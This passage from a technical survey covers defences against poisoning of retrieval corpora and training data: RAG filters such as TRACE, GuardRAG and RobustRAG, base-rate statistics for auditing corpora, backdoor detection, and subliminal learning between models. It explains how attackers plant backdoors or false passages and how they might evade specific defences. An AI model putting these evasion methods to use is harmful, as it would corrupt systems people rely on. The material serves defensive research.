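Neither method labels pages as good or bad, so Pathmanathan and colleagues report no recall or false-positive rate. The closest equivalent to a false alarm is a search that no longer finds a good page. They describe this loss as minimal, but with RAGPart, a third of the searches that had found a good page no longer did, which is a large loss for stopping a rare attack.

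How much RAGMask harms retrieval depends on the size of the drop it tolerates. In a further test on FiQA, its strictest setting cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 7%, but it also cut the rate of finding a good page from 74% to 66%. A looser setting kept that rate at 73% but let the attack succeed 28% of the time.

RAGPart stores ten embeddings per document, or about 27 million for Natural Questions, but it does most of the extra work before any question arrives. RAGMask runs when a question arrives. If the search fetches 20 documents of 500 tokens each and RAGMask hides ten tokens at a time, the retrieval model computes 1,000 extra embeddings per question.

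Both defences assume that the planted page would not rank highly without the added text. A page that says Mount Everest is in Spain matches a question about where Everest is, and Pathmanathan and colleagues accept that no check at the search stage can reject it. The thirty pages about Lake Orrin would get through for the same reason. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, false statements with no added text succeeded on 57% to 100% of the questions.

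### Checks on the retrieved group

After the search, the system has a handful of passages instead of millions, so it can examine them together. Two recent methods look for signs that several of them belong to one campaign.

#### TRACE

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for words that push the model towards the same answer in several passages. Their method, TRACE, gives the model one passage at a time and measures how strongly each token affects the chance that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and y is that phrase,

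influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

where the gradient is with respect to xᵢ. TRACE then has two stages:

1. In each passage, take the five most influential tokens, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and join any that are next to each other. Keep a phrase if it appears in enough of the passages.
2. For each phrase kept, measure which tokens most affect the chance that the model will write that phrase. Raise an alarm if a token from the phrase is among the top three in enough passages.

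If all five passages about Europe's deepest lake name Lake Orrin, "Orrin" should pass both stages. The operator then learns that something is wrong and what the planted answer is, and a reviewer could search the whole corpus for that answer. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE identified at least part of the planted answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and over 70% of the time on HotpotQA.

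Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG's passages with six open models of modest size. They report that it caught over 90% of attacks in nearly all cases and that false alarms can be kept below 10%, but at different settings. The table gives results for a middle setting.

| Passages retrieved | Planted among them | Attacked questions flagged | Clean questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 13% |
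| 5 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 58% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 85% |

TRACE raised an alarm less often on questions with one planted passage than on clean questions, so at this setting it gives no useful evidence that a single passage was planted. With more passages retrieved, chance repetitions of words set off most of the alarms, and the operator would need to raise the thresholds.

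TRACE also raises false alarms when clean passages agree on the correct answer. Chen and colleagues collected 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, and the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. False alarms are therefore most likely on the questions that are most useful for a retrieval system, those that several good sources answer in the same way.

If one question in 1,000 retrieves five planted passages, then out of 100,000 questions, TRACE at the middle setting would flag about 88 of the 100 attacked ones and about 13,100 clean ones. Roughly one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first check that selects cases for closer inspection, not as an automatic block. With Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE took about one second per question, while RAGForensics, an earlier method that uses a language model to judge the passages, took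 nine. TRACE needs the model's gradients, so it can't run on a model that the operator reaches only through a company's service.

#### GuardRAG

Jiao and colleagues' method uses only embeddings. They found that passages planted for the same question are usually more like one another than genuine passages on the subject are. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted passages were on average closer to one another than to the genuine ones.

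GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops any that are almost identical to a higher-ranked one. It then sorts the rest into groups by repeatedly merging the closest ones, up to a distance limit that it sets for each question. To find the limit, it lists each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour in order of size and takes the middle of the largest jump in the list. If this limit is above a fixed cap of about 0.70, the method merges nothing. Each group of at least three passages gets a score:

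score = r × log(n + 1) ÷ σ

Here r is the similarity between the question and the centre of the group, n is the number of passages in the group, and σ is their average distance from the centre. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score, so it targets large, tight groups that closely match the question.

In one GuardRAG example, the question was which honour Kasper Schmeichel's father received in 1992. Five planted passages called the father the world's best defender, although he was a goalkeeper. The sorted distances jumped from 0.36 to 0.61, which put the limit at 0.49. The five passages merged into one group, GuardRAG removed it, and the model answered correctly from the rest.

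The main test used 100 questions from each of the three sets. The table shows the results against PoisonedRAG's passages, five per question, with attack success averaged over six language models.

| Question set | Planted passages removed | Genuine passages removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100% | 6% | 0.8% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 3% | 4.0% |
| MS MARCO | 95% | 10% | 8.0% |

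GuardRAG always removes the top-scoring group of three or more passages, even when there has been no attack. On unmodified clean results, it removed 11.4% of the passages, and 90% of the answers were still correct. Adding reworded versions of correct passages raised the share removed to 35.6% and lowered accuracy to 72%.

In another example, a question about which county Macungie is in, the distance limit came out just under the cap, and five planted passages and four genuine ones merged into a single group. GuardRAG removed all nine, leaving only an irrelevant passage. The model still answered correctly, presumably from what it had learned in training. Removing near-duplicates had not helped because the closest pair of planted passages had a cosine similarity of about 0.94, below the 0.98 at which GuardRAG drops a copy. Two of the genuine passages were more similar to each other than any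 two planted ones.

An attacker who knows about GuardRAG can make the poisoned passages less similar to one another. Jiao and colleagues simulated an attacker who could test passages against the defence and pick the least similar ones. The attack succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without GuardRAG. GuardRAG never removes a group smaller than three, so an attacker could also plant fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* studies attacks that use only one passage per question.

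### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a method from Xiang and colleagues, limits how much any one passage can influence the answer instead of trying to identify the planted passages. For some questions, this comes with a mathematical guarantee.

The model answers the question several times, each time seeing only one passage or a small group of them, and the program combines the answers. The simplest way to combine them is a vote, which works for multiple-choice questions and ignores answers of "I don't know". Suppose the question is which of several lakes is Europe's deepest, and the system retrieves ten passages, two of them planted. The planted passages have pushed the two lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top ten, leaving eight. The attacker controls the two votes that come from the planted passages and does best by adding both to the runner-up.

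| Votes from the eight genuine passages | After the two planted votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right lake 6, runner-up 1, don't know 1 | 6 to 3 | Right lake is certain to win |
| Right lake 5, runner-up 3 | 5 to 5 | No guarantee |
| Right lake 4, runner-up 3, don't know 1 | 4 to 5 | Attacker can win |
| Right lake 3, don't know 5 | 3 to 2 | Right lake is certain to win |
| Right lake 2, don't know 6 | 2 to 2 | No guarantee |

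The winning answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is greater than the number of planted passages, which here means a lead of at least three votes. This holds whatever the planted passages say and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. If the genuine passages themselves favour a wrong answer, the method protects that wrong answer.

Free-form answers need a different method, because "Everest" and "the highest peak is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that reach a minimum count. The model then answers the question from these keywords alone. If the minimum is three, two planted passages can't get "Orrin" onto the list unless a genuine passage also mentions it. For long answers, RobustRAG adds up the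 probabilities the model gives each possible next token when it reads each passage separately, so no passage can add more than 1 to a token's total.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly when nobody attacked, and its developers could guarantee a correct answer for 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly, with no guaranteed answers. Against actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. Most of the tests assumed a small number of bad passages, such as one in ten.

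The guarantee fails when there are as many planted passages as genuine ones that contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody could answer reliably from the passages alone in that case. Many questions have only one or two good sources. The method also assumes that a single passage, or a small group, is enough to answer the question, so it suits "Which county is Macungie in?" better than a question that requires combining a contract with a later amendment. The language model also has to run several times per question, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical for many real systems.

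RobustRAG gives each retrieved passage one vote, so someone who owns thirty travel sites could fill all ten places and control all ten votes. If provenance records show that the sites share an owner, an operator could group their passages so that the owner gets only one vote.

Jiao and colleagues also tested RobustRAG with ten retrieved passages, using GPT-4o and Llama-2-13B. The next table shows their results beside TRACE's, which are for five retrieved passages.

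| Planted passages | TRACE: attacks flagged | GuardRAG: attacks that succeed | RobustRAG: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Can't remove a single passage | Guarantee possible |
| 3 | 23% | 0–12% | 20–33% |
| 5 | 88% | 0–8% | 30–76% |

GuardRAG works best when there are many planted passages, and RobustRAG's guarantee covers cases with very few, so an operator might want to use both. These studies did not test the combination. It could backfire, because GuardRAG sometimes removes genuine passages that agree with each other, and RobustRAG needs those passages for the correct answer to win its vote.

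### Archives that have to hold toxic text

Some retrieval corpora need to contain toxic text. A moderation team may want an assistant that finds earlier cases of harassment, so the archive it searches is mostly harassment. Medical notes quote distressed patients, and court files reproduce threats word for word. If a toxicity filter removed these records on entry, an assistant asked whether a man had threatened his neighbour before might reply that it found no such record. That error is worse than showing the user an unpleasant quotation, and the user would have no way of noticing it.

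In such an archive, the operator can store the toxicity score as a label and use it at search time. The system can then show the record to moderators but not to the public, and can mark the passage as quoted material in the model's input. These records also need a label for truth. A court file contains claims from both sides, some of which may be false, and an assistant that retrieves only one side's filing could repeat it as fact. A moderation archive may also hold messages written to instruct an AI system. The operator has to keep these as evidence while making sure that the assistant doesn't act on them.

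There is little direct evidence on how toxic passages change a model's answers, since the studies of retrieval defences measured wrong answers instead. *RealToxicityPrompts* showed that prompts can draw toxic text out of pretrained models, and a retrieved passage is part of the prompt, so toxic passages probably have some of the same effect. The size of the effect may depend on the task. For example, a chatbot with safety training that summarises a complaint may produce less toxic text than a pretrained model that continues an insult.

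An operator can measure how toxic passages affect their own system's answers. They would collect questions whose search results include passages with high toxicity scores, have the assistant answer each one with and without those passages, and compare the answers for tone and accuracy. People should read the pairs that differ, because a classifier would give a high toxicity score to an answer that accurately quotes a threat from a court file, even though the user may have asked for that quote.

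## Measuring what a screen misses

An operator can see how toxic passages affect an assistant by reading a few hundred pairs of answers. A pretraining corpus is too large to read in full, so a developer has to use test results and samples to estimate how much poison a screen missed. These figures are easy to misread when poisoned documents are very rare.

The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues trained on had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if we assume 1,000 tokens per document. The corpus sizes in *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) imply averages of about 470 tokens per document for C4, 710 for FineWeb and 1,590 for the Pile. If 250 of the 260 million documents contain poison, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor, the base rate is about one in a million.

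### How rare poison affects precision

Take a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags about 248 of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones, which is 2.6 million. Only about one flagged document in 10,500 is poisoned. The general formula is

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same formula to alarms about computer break-ins. He concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how useful such a detector can be. In the example corpus, raising recall to 100% would catch two or three more poisoned documents and hardly change the precision. Lowering the false-positive rate makes a much larger difference.

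| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,600,000 | 248 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 260,000 | 248 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,600 | 248 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in a million | 260 | 248 | About half |

Precision depends on the base rate, recall and false-positive rate, so *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) lists all three among the figures to report for any dataset that a detector helped to define.

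A detector's false-positive rate is easier to measure than its miss rate. When poison is this rare, nearly everything the detector flags is clean, so the share of the corpus it flags is almost exactly its false-positive rate. The developer has to measure this on the corpus itself, because the rate on benchmark text can be much lower. Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues set the threshold of their main detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written benchmark text. They then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when language models had written almost none of the web. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

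### Removal or human review

A document of 1,000 tokens takes about three minutes to read. Reading all 2.6 million flagged documents would take 130,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work.

Reviewers would also miss some of the poison. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans that showed cancer and 50 that did not to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers than when they viewed all 100 scans together, half of which showed cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists. It also describes an experiment in which only one of seven remedies helped people find more rare targets. That remedy mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused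 more false alarms. This evidence comes from image searches, so the figures may not carry over to reading text. But one in 10,500 is rarer than cancer in a screening clinic, and Axelsson expected that people who see mostly false alarms soon learn to ignore them.

If reviewers wrongly cleared 30% of the 248 poisoned documents, about 77 would stay in the corpus, counting the two or three that the detector missed. Removing everything flagged would leave only those two or three, but would delete 1% of the corpus. For pretraining, removal is usually better despite the very low precision, unless the false alarms fall mainly on one kind of text. A screen that behaved like Visokay and colleagues' detector, for example, would delete more than a quarter of the bilingual pages.

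Removing flagged documents doesn't show the developer whether anyone attacked the corpus. It makes sense to remove them all and then have people read a small share, such as those with the highest scores or those from sources with unusually many flags.

Review is practical for smaller corpora. In a fine-tuning corpus of 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, the same detector would flag about 50 poisoned examples and 100 clean ones, which one person could read in a day. For an internal wiki of 5,000 pages with one planted page, the reviewer would check about 51 pages.

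### Random audits and the rule of three

A developer could also read a random sample of the corpus without using a detector. If a share p of the documents contains poison, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes any is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 documents from the example corpus, which would take one person more than three months to read, that chance is about 1%.

The same formula gives the most that a clean audit can rule out. To find the highest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance of finding nothing to 5%:

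(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen one. The table applies it to the example corpus.

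| Documents read, no poison found | Highest plausible share | Poisoned documents that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 780,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 78,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 7,800 |
| 3.1 million | About 0.0001% | 250 |

Ruling out the presence of 250 poisoned documents would take about 90 years of reading, longer than reviewing everything the detector flagged. This assumes the reader recognises every poisoned document they read. A reader who recognised 70% of them would have to read about 4.5 million documents.

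Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of the base rate can make a detector look more precise than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against putting such limits into later calculations. After a clean audit of 10,000 documents, the limit is 0.03%. With that as the base rate, the precision of the 99% detector comes out at one in 35 instead of one in 10,500, which overstates it by a factor of 300.

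The rule also applies to tests of a detector on clean text. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, work through the example of a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, every positive result is correct. If it gives a false alarm for one in 13,000 people without the condition, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. A detector that flagged none of 13,000 clean documents could still have a false-positive rate of 3 in 13,000, which would mean 60,000 false alarms in the example corpus.

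Lawyers who search large collections for evidence often sample the documents their search rejected to estimate elusion, the share of those documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In a corpus of 260 million, two points are 5.2 million documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) notes that a sample's margin of error does not carry over to an estimate of recall. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, a screen with 99% recall would miss two or three of them and a useless screen would miss them all. In either case, a sample of 2,399 documents that passed the screen would almost certainly contain none.

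An audit works much better if the developer can guess where the poison is. If all 250 poisoned documents came from newly registered websites that supplied 2 million documents to the corpus, a sample of 10,000 documents from those sites would have a 71% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Visokay and colleagues used a similar design to study rare kinds of page, dividing websites into six tiers by how central they are in the web's network of links and sampling each tier separately. A developer would still need to sample the rest of the corpus too, since an attacker might use old, respectable sites.

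### When the number planted is unknown

A screen with recall r misses (1 − r)N of the N items an attacker planted. Unlike the attacker, the developer doesn't know N.

| Recall | Left if 250 planted | Left if 2,500 planted | Left if 25,000 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25 | 250 |
| 90% | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 60% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Recall alone can't show that a corpus is safe. A screen with recall r multiplies the number of documents an attacker must plant by 1 ÷ (1 − r). With 99% recall, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus has to plant 25,000.

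If reviewers confirm that c of the flagged documents are poisoned, the developer can estimate the total number of poisoned documents, N, as c ÷ r, where r is the screen's recall for that kind of poison. Finding 200 with a recall of 80% suggests that the attacker planted about 250 and that about 50 remain. If the screen finds none, either the data contains no poison or the screen can't detect the kind it contains.

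Several detectors together can give some idea of N without a known recall. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a method for estimating the size of a population to the search for relevant documents. In its simplest form,

number missed ≈ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of documents found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. If 20 confirmed documents were flagged by one detector only and 10 by exactly two, about 20 more have escaped all of them. The estimate is too low when the detectors tend to miss the same documents. Visokay and colleagues found that the misses of their two detectors were moderately correlated, although one was a trained classifier and the other relied on perplexity. If all the detectors were blind to the thirty polite pages about Lake Orrin, those pages would add nothing to either count.

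### Planted test items

To measure recall directly, a developer can plant test items in the corpus and count how many the screen catches. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the kinds of poison to test and write or collect examples of each. Use harmless behaviours, such as answers that rhyme after a trigger.
2. Match the examples to the corpus in length, format and topic. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so a test with 50-token snippets would say little about them.
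3. Add the examples to a copy of the corpus before any cleaning, together with matched clean items, and record an identifier for each.
4. Run the whole screen, including human review. The reviewers shouldn't know which items are tests.
5. Count the test items caught, discard the copy, and search the final corpus for any that leaked into it.

The last step matters because a hundred leaked examples of one backdoor would be close to the number that planted a backdoor in the larger models Souly and colleagues tested. If the screen rewrites text, searching for the original wording won't find leaked examples, which is another reason to use a separate copy and harmless behaviours.

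The matched clean items show whether the screen is reacting to the poison or to something else about the documents. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues made this comparison in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), using code from Poison Fountain, the service that tries to get corrupted material into training data. They found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. A public cleaning pipeline for code kept 93.6% of the service's output and 95.0% of real code. As a poison detector, the pipeline would have a recall of 6.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.0%, little better than removing files at random. Its designers built it to judge format and general quality, not correctness.

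**How precise the estimate is.** If the screen catches 98 of 100 test items, the estimated recall is 98%, but the true figure could be higher or lower. The textbook formula for a 95% interval gives 95.3% to 100.7%, which is impossible at the upper end. Wilson's formula works better near 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of test items and z is 1.96. If the screen catches 98 of 100 test items, the interval runs from about 93% to 99%, so the share missed could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. If an attacker planted 5,000 documents, between about 28 and 350 would remain, and the attack could fail or succeed depending on where in that range the number falls. If the screen catches 980 of 1,000, the range shrinks to between 65 and 153.

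These intervals assume that test items pass or fail independently. A hundred copies of one template with different names filled in will mostly pass or fail together, so they give little more information than a single item.

A recall estimate from planted poison applies only to poison like the planted items. A perplexity filter that catches 98 of 100 gibberish documents could still miss every fluent false claim. The developer therefore needs a separate recall figure for each kind of poison rather than an average. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports tests of a filter for multimodal data against 19 kinds of poison. The filter's recall averaged 98.4% and never fell below 90.0%, with a mean false-positive rate of 5.4%. Three competing filters had average recalls between 7.4% and 46.9%. The lowest figure matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the kind of poison that a screen handles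 worst.

### Unfamiliar poison and informed testers

A developer who adjusts a screen until it catches the test items will overestimate its recall on other items. To avoid this, the developer can keep some kinds of poison entirely hidden from the people who build the screen and set its thresholds. Holding out a few examples of every kind is not enough, because the screen will have learned what each kind looks like from the rest. With five kinds, the developer can build the screen on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each kind has been held out once.

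Testing a detector on data similar to its training data can inflate its estimated recall. One of the test sets used by Visokay and colleagues came from the same collection as the detector's training data. When they excluded it, estimated recall on English text written entirely by AI fell from 89.9% to 72.5%.

Test sets can also contain accidental clues that make poison easier to detect. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) studied defences for retrieval corpora in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. The code that Zou and colleagues released for their attack puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, and at least 8 of 21 published evaluations used poison built this way. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the search still returned 93% of the passages, but RAGuard, a filter that checks perplexity and similarity to the question, missed 76.3% of them, up from 19.1%. They tested their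 own reconstruction of RAGuard, so the original may behave somewhat differently.

They also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. Many evaluations report how often a random poisoned item outscores a random clean one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In one test, Kumar and Sahaym removed a difference in length between poisoned and clean medical passages. Their detector still ranked a poisoned passage above a clean one 95.3% of the time, but its miss rate at the chosen threshold rose from zero to 98.6% because the poisoned passages' scores had dropped below that threshold. Even with the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%. A developer should therefore measure recall at the threshold the screen will use.

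The hardest test of a screen is to give people full knowledge of how it works and ask them to get poisoned text past it. The testers should not be the people who built the screen, and the developer should record how many attempts they made. The testers must also show that whatever gets through still works as poison, since text that has lost its trigger or false claim is no threat. In Kumar and Sahaym's test of this kind, 97.7% of the poisoned documents got past their own detector, and they do not claim it works as a defence. A low figure would be encouraging, but it would apply only to testers with that much skill and time.

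### Judging clusters by samples

Some filters save computation by having a language model judge a sample of the corpus and then applying the result to similar documents. TBDFiltering, the method that Busa-Fekete and colleagues developed to select high-quality text, computes an embedding for each text and arranges the texts in a tree of clusters. Starting with the whole collection, it works as follows:

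1. Take 100 random texts from a cluster and have a language model rate each from 0 to 5.
2. If the average is high enough, keep the whole cluster. If it is low enough, discard the whole cluster.
3. If the average falls in between, split the cluster into smaller ones and repeat.

The language model rated fewer than 10% of the texts. Models trained on the selected text did 1% to 5% better on average, in relative terms, than models trained on unfiltered text. The method relies on the tree containing clusters that are nearly all good or nearly all bad.

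That assumption fails for poison. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents fell into one cluster of 100,000 otherwise good ones. A sample of 100 would have a 22% chance of including at least one. Even if it did, and the language model rated the poison 0, the cluster's average would hardly change and the filter would keep all 250. Under one of the two sets of thresholds that Busa-Fekete and colleagues used, a cluster needs an average of 3 to pass, so one in which a quarter of the texts scored 0 and the rest scored 4 would just pass.

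The sample also measures a cluster less precisely than it seems to. Busa-Fekete and colleagues put the error in a cluster's average at roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inequality in their proof gives an error bound of about 0.14 for a single cluster at 95% confidence, although they used a less cautious calculation in their experiments. By the rule of three, if none of 100 sampled texts are bad, 3% of the cluster's texts could still be bad.

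A developer can use this kind of filter for quality and run a separate poison detector on every document in the clusters it keeps. If the language model recognises a poisoned document in a sample, the developer should search the whole corpus for similar documents and others from the same source, whatever the cluster's average.

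## Why a corpus that passes can still be poisoned

Running every score on a corpus and removing whatever exceeds a threshold does not show that the rest is clean. Poisoned documents can be too rare for an audit to rule them out. Even if people could read everything, they could miss poison that looks just like natural data, or harm that comes from many items together but from none alone. Attackers may also know the filters, and each score covers only some kinds of harm. Researchers have a partial answer to each of these problems, and some have designed training methods that limit the effect of poison without finding it.

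### Poison that looks like natural data

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. A feature here is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears in a picture.

In one experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats. The altered pictures still showed cats and were still correctly labelled, but the trained model became more likely to answer "cat" when somebody added a hat to a picture of something else. In another experiment, the researchers left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture was enough to make a model answer "tennis ball", because of how the photographs with that label happened to look.

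The problem also arises with text, where phrase counts show the same link to rhyming answers for "violet umbrella" as for "write me a limerick".

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector relies on an assumption and fails when that assumption is false. They support this with examples and do not prove that detection is impossible. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the model's representations. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't improve the model's performance on clean ones.

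Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average score on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. Suppose a model rhymes after "violet umbrella" 20% of the time when it has trained on 30 poisoned examples, and 23% of the time when it has trained on 31. The strength at 30 is then 3 percentage points. One more photograph of a rare dog breed makes a model noticeably better at that breed, while one more photograph with grass in it changes very little.

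The assumption is only that the trigger is stronger than any natural feature that occurs in equally many examples. The reasoning is that a working backdoor must have a large effect with all the poison present and almost none without it, so the score must rise steeply at some point as poison is added. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

The researchers use this assumption, and a second one that the effects of individual training examples roughly add up, to prove that a search for the strongest feature returns exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is stronger than the other features by a wide enough margin. The exact search takes too long, so they tested an approximation on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the images. They removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth in one case) and trained again.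 In every case, the new model was about as accurate on images with the trigger as on images without it.

In the first attack, for example, accuracy on triggered images was 19.9% with no defence, 31.0% after filtering with spectral signatures and 85.1% after filtering by strength. An older method, which assumes that poison doesn't help with clean data, did slightly better on six of the eight attacks but only partly stopped the other two.

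These results don't carry over easily to a web corpus. The team trained 100,000 models for each attack to estimate the strengths. When 5% of the images were poisoned, models trained on random halves of the data had already learned the trigger fully, so one more poisoned image changed almost nothing and the strength was close to zero. The team had to use smaller subsets, but a developer who doesn't know how much poison there is wouldn't know what subset size to choose.

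The assumption is also doubtful for planted claims. A model probably learns about Lake Orrin from thirty planted pages as quickly as it learns about an equally obscure real lake from thirty accurate ones, so a filter for strong features would remove both sets of pages.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

Most screens score one item at a time, and a collection can be harmful even when a careful reader would pass every item in it. The most striking example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they repeated with open models:

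1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data. The students still picked up the teacher's preference. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and in up to 50.4% afterwards. Number sequences such as "845, 778, 982" contain nothing a toxicity classifier could detect, and even influence scores often failed to trace such a preference to its source.

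Cloud and colleagues also proved that this should happen when teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version of the reasoning starts with a teacher whose parameters differ from the student's by a small shift d. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one small step of size η changes its parameters by ηJᵀJd. Multiplying this change by d shows whether it points towards the teacher:

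d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The proof covers a single small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. It also treats the teacher as a slightly altered copy of the student, while the teacher in the procedure above is the same model with an added instruction.

If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs no longer differ by Jd and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats that conclusion. If that conclusion held, a developer could safely use numbers or code from an unrelated model.

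Later evidence is less reassuring. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted a transfer only when a student was more likely to name the animal than every control student, all of which had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
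|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is possible but usually weak, though one Pythia student with a different starting point gained 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. The preferences were all for animals, apart from a few trees and colours, so the table gives little evidence about more harmful traits.

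Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters, because it disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the parameters. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on context. When they left out the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that the wolf student had trained with, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

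Another of their tests shows most clearly that the signal can lie in the collection as a whole. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so no list had any pattern linking one number to the next. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. No single list could have identified the teacher, because only the totals over about 10,000 lists differed from normal.

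One of the two main replies is to disturb the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. Shuffling wouldn't have helped with the Pythia models, which learned from frequencies that it leaves unchanged.

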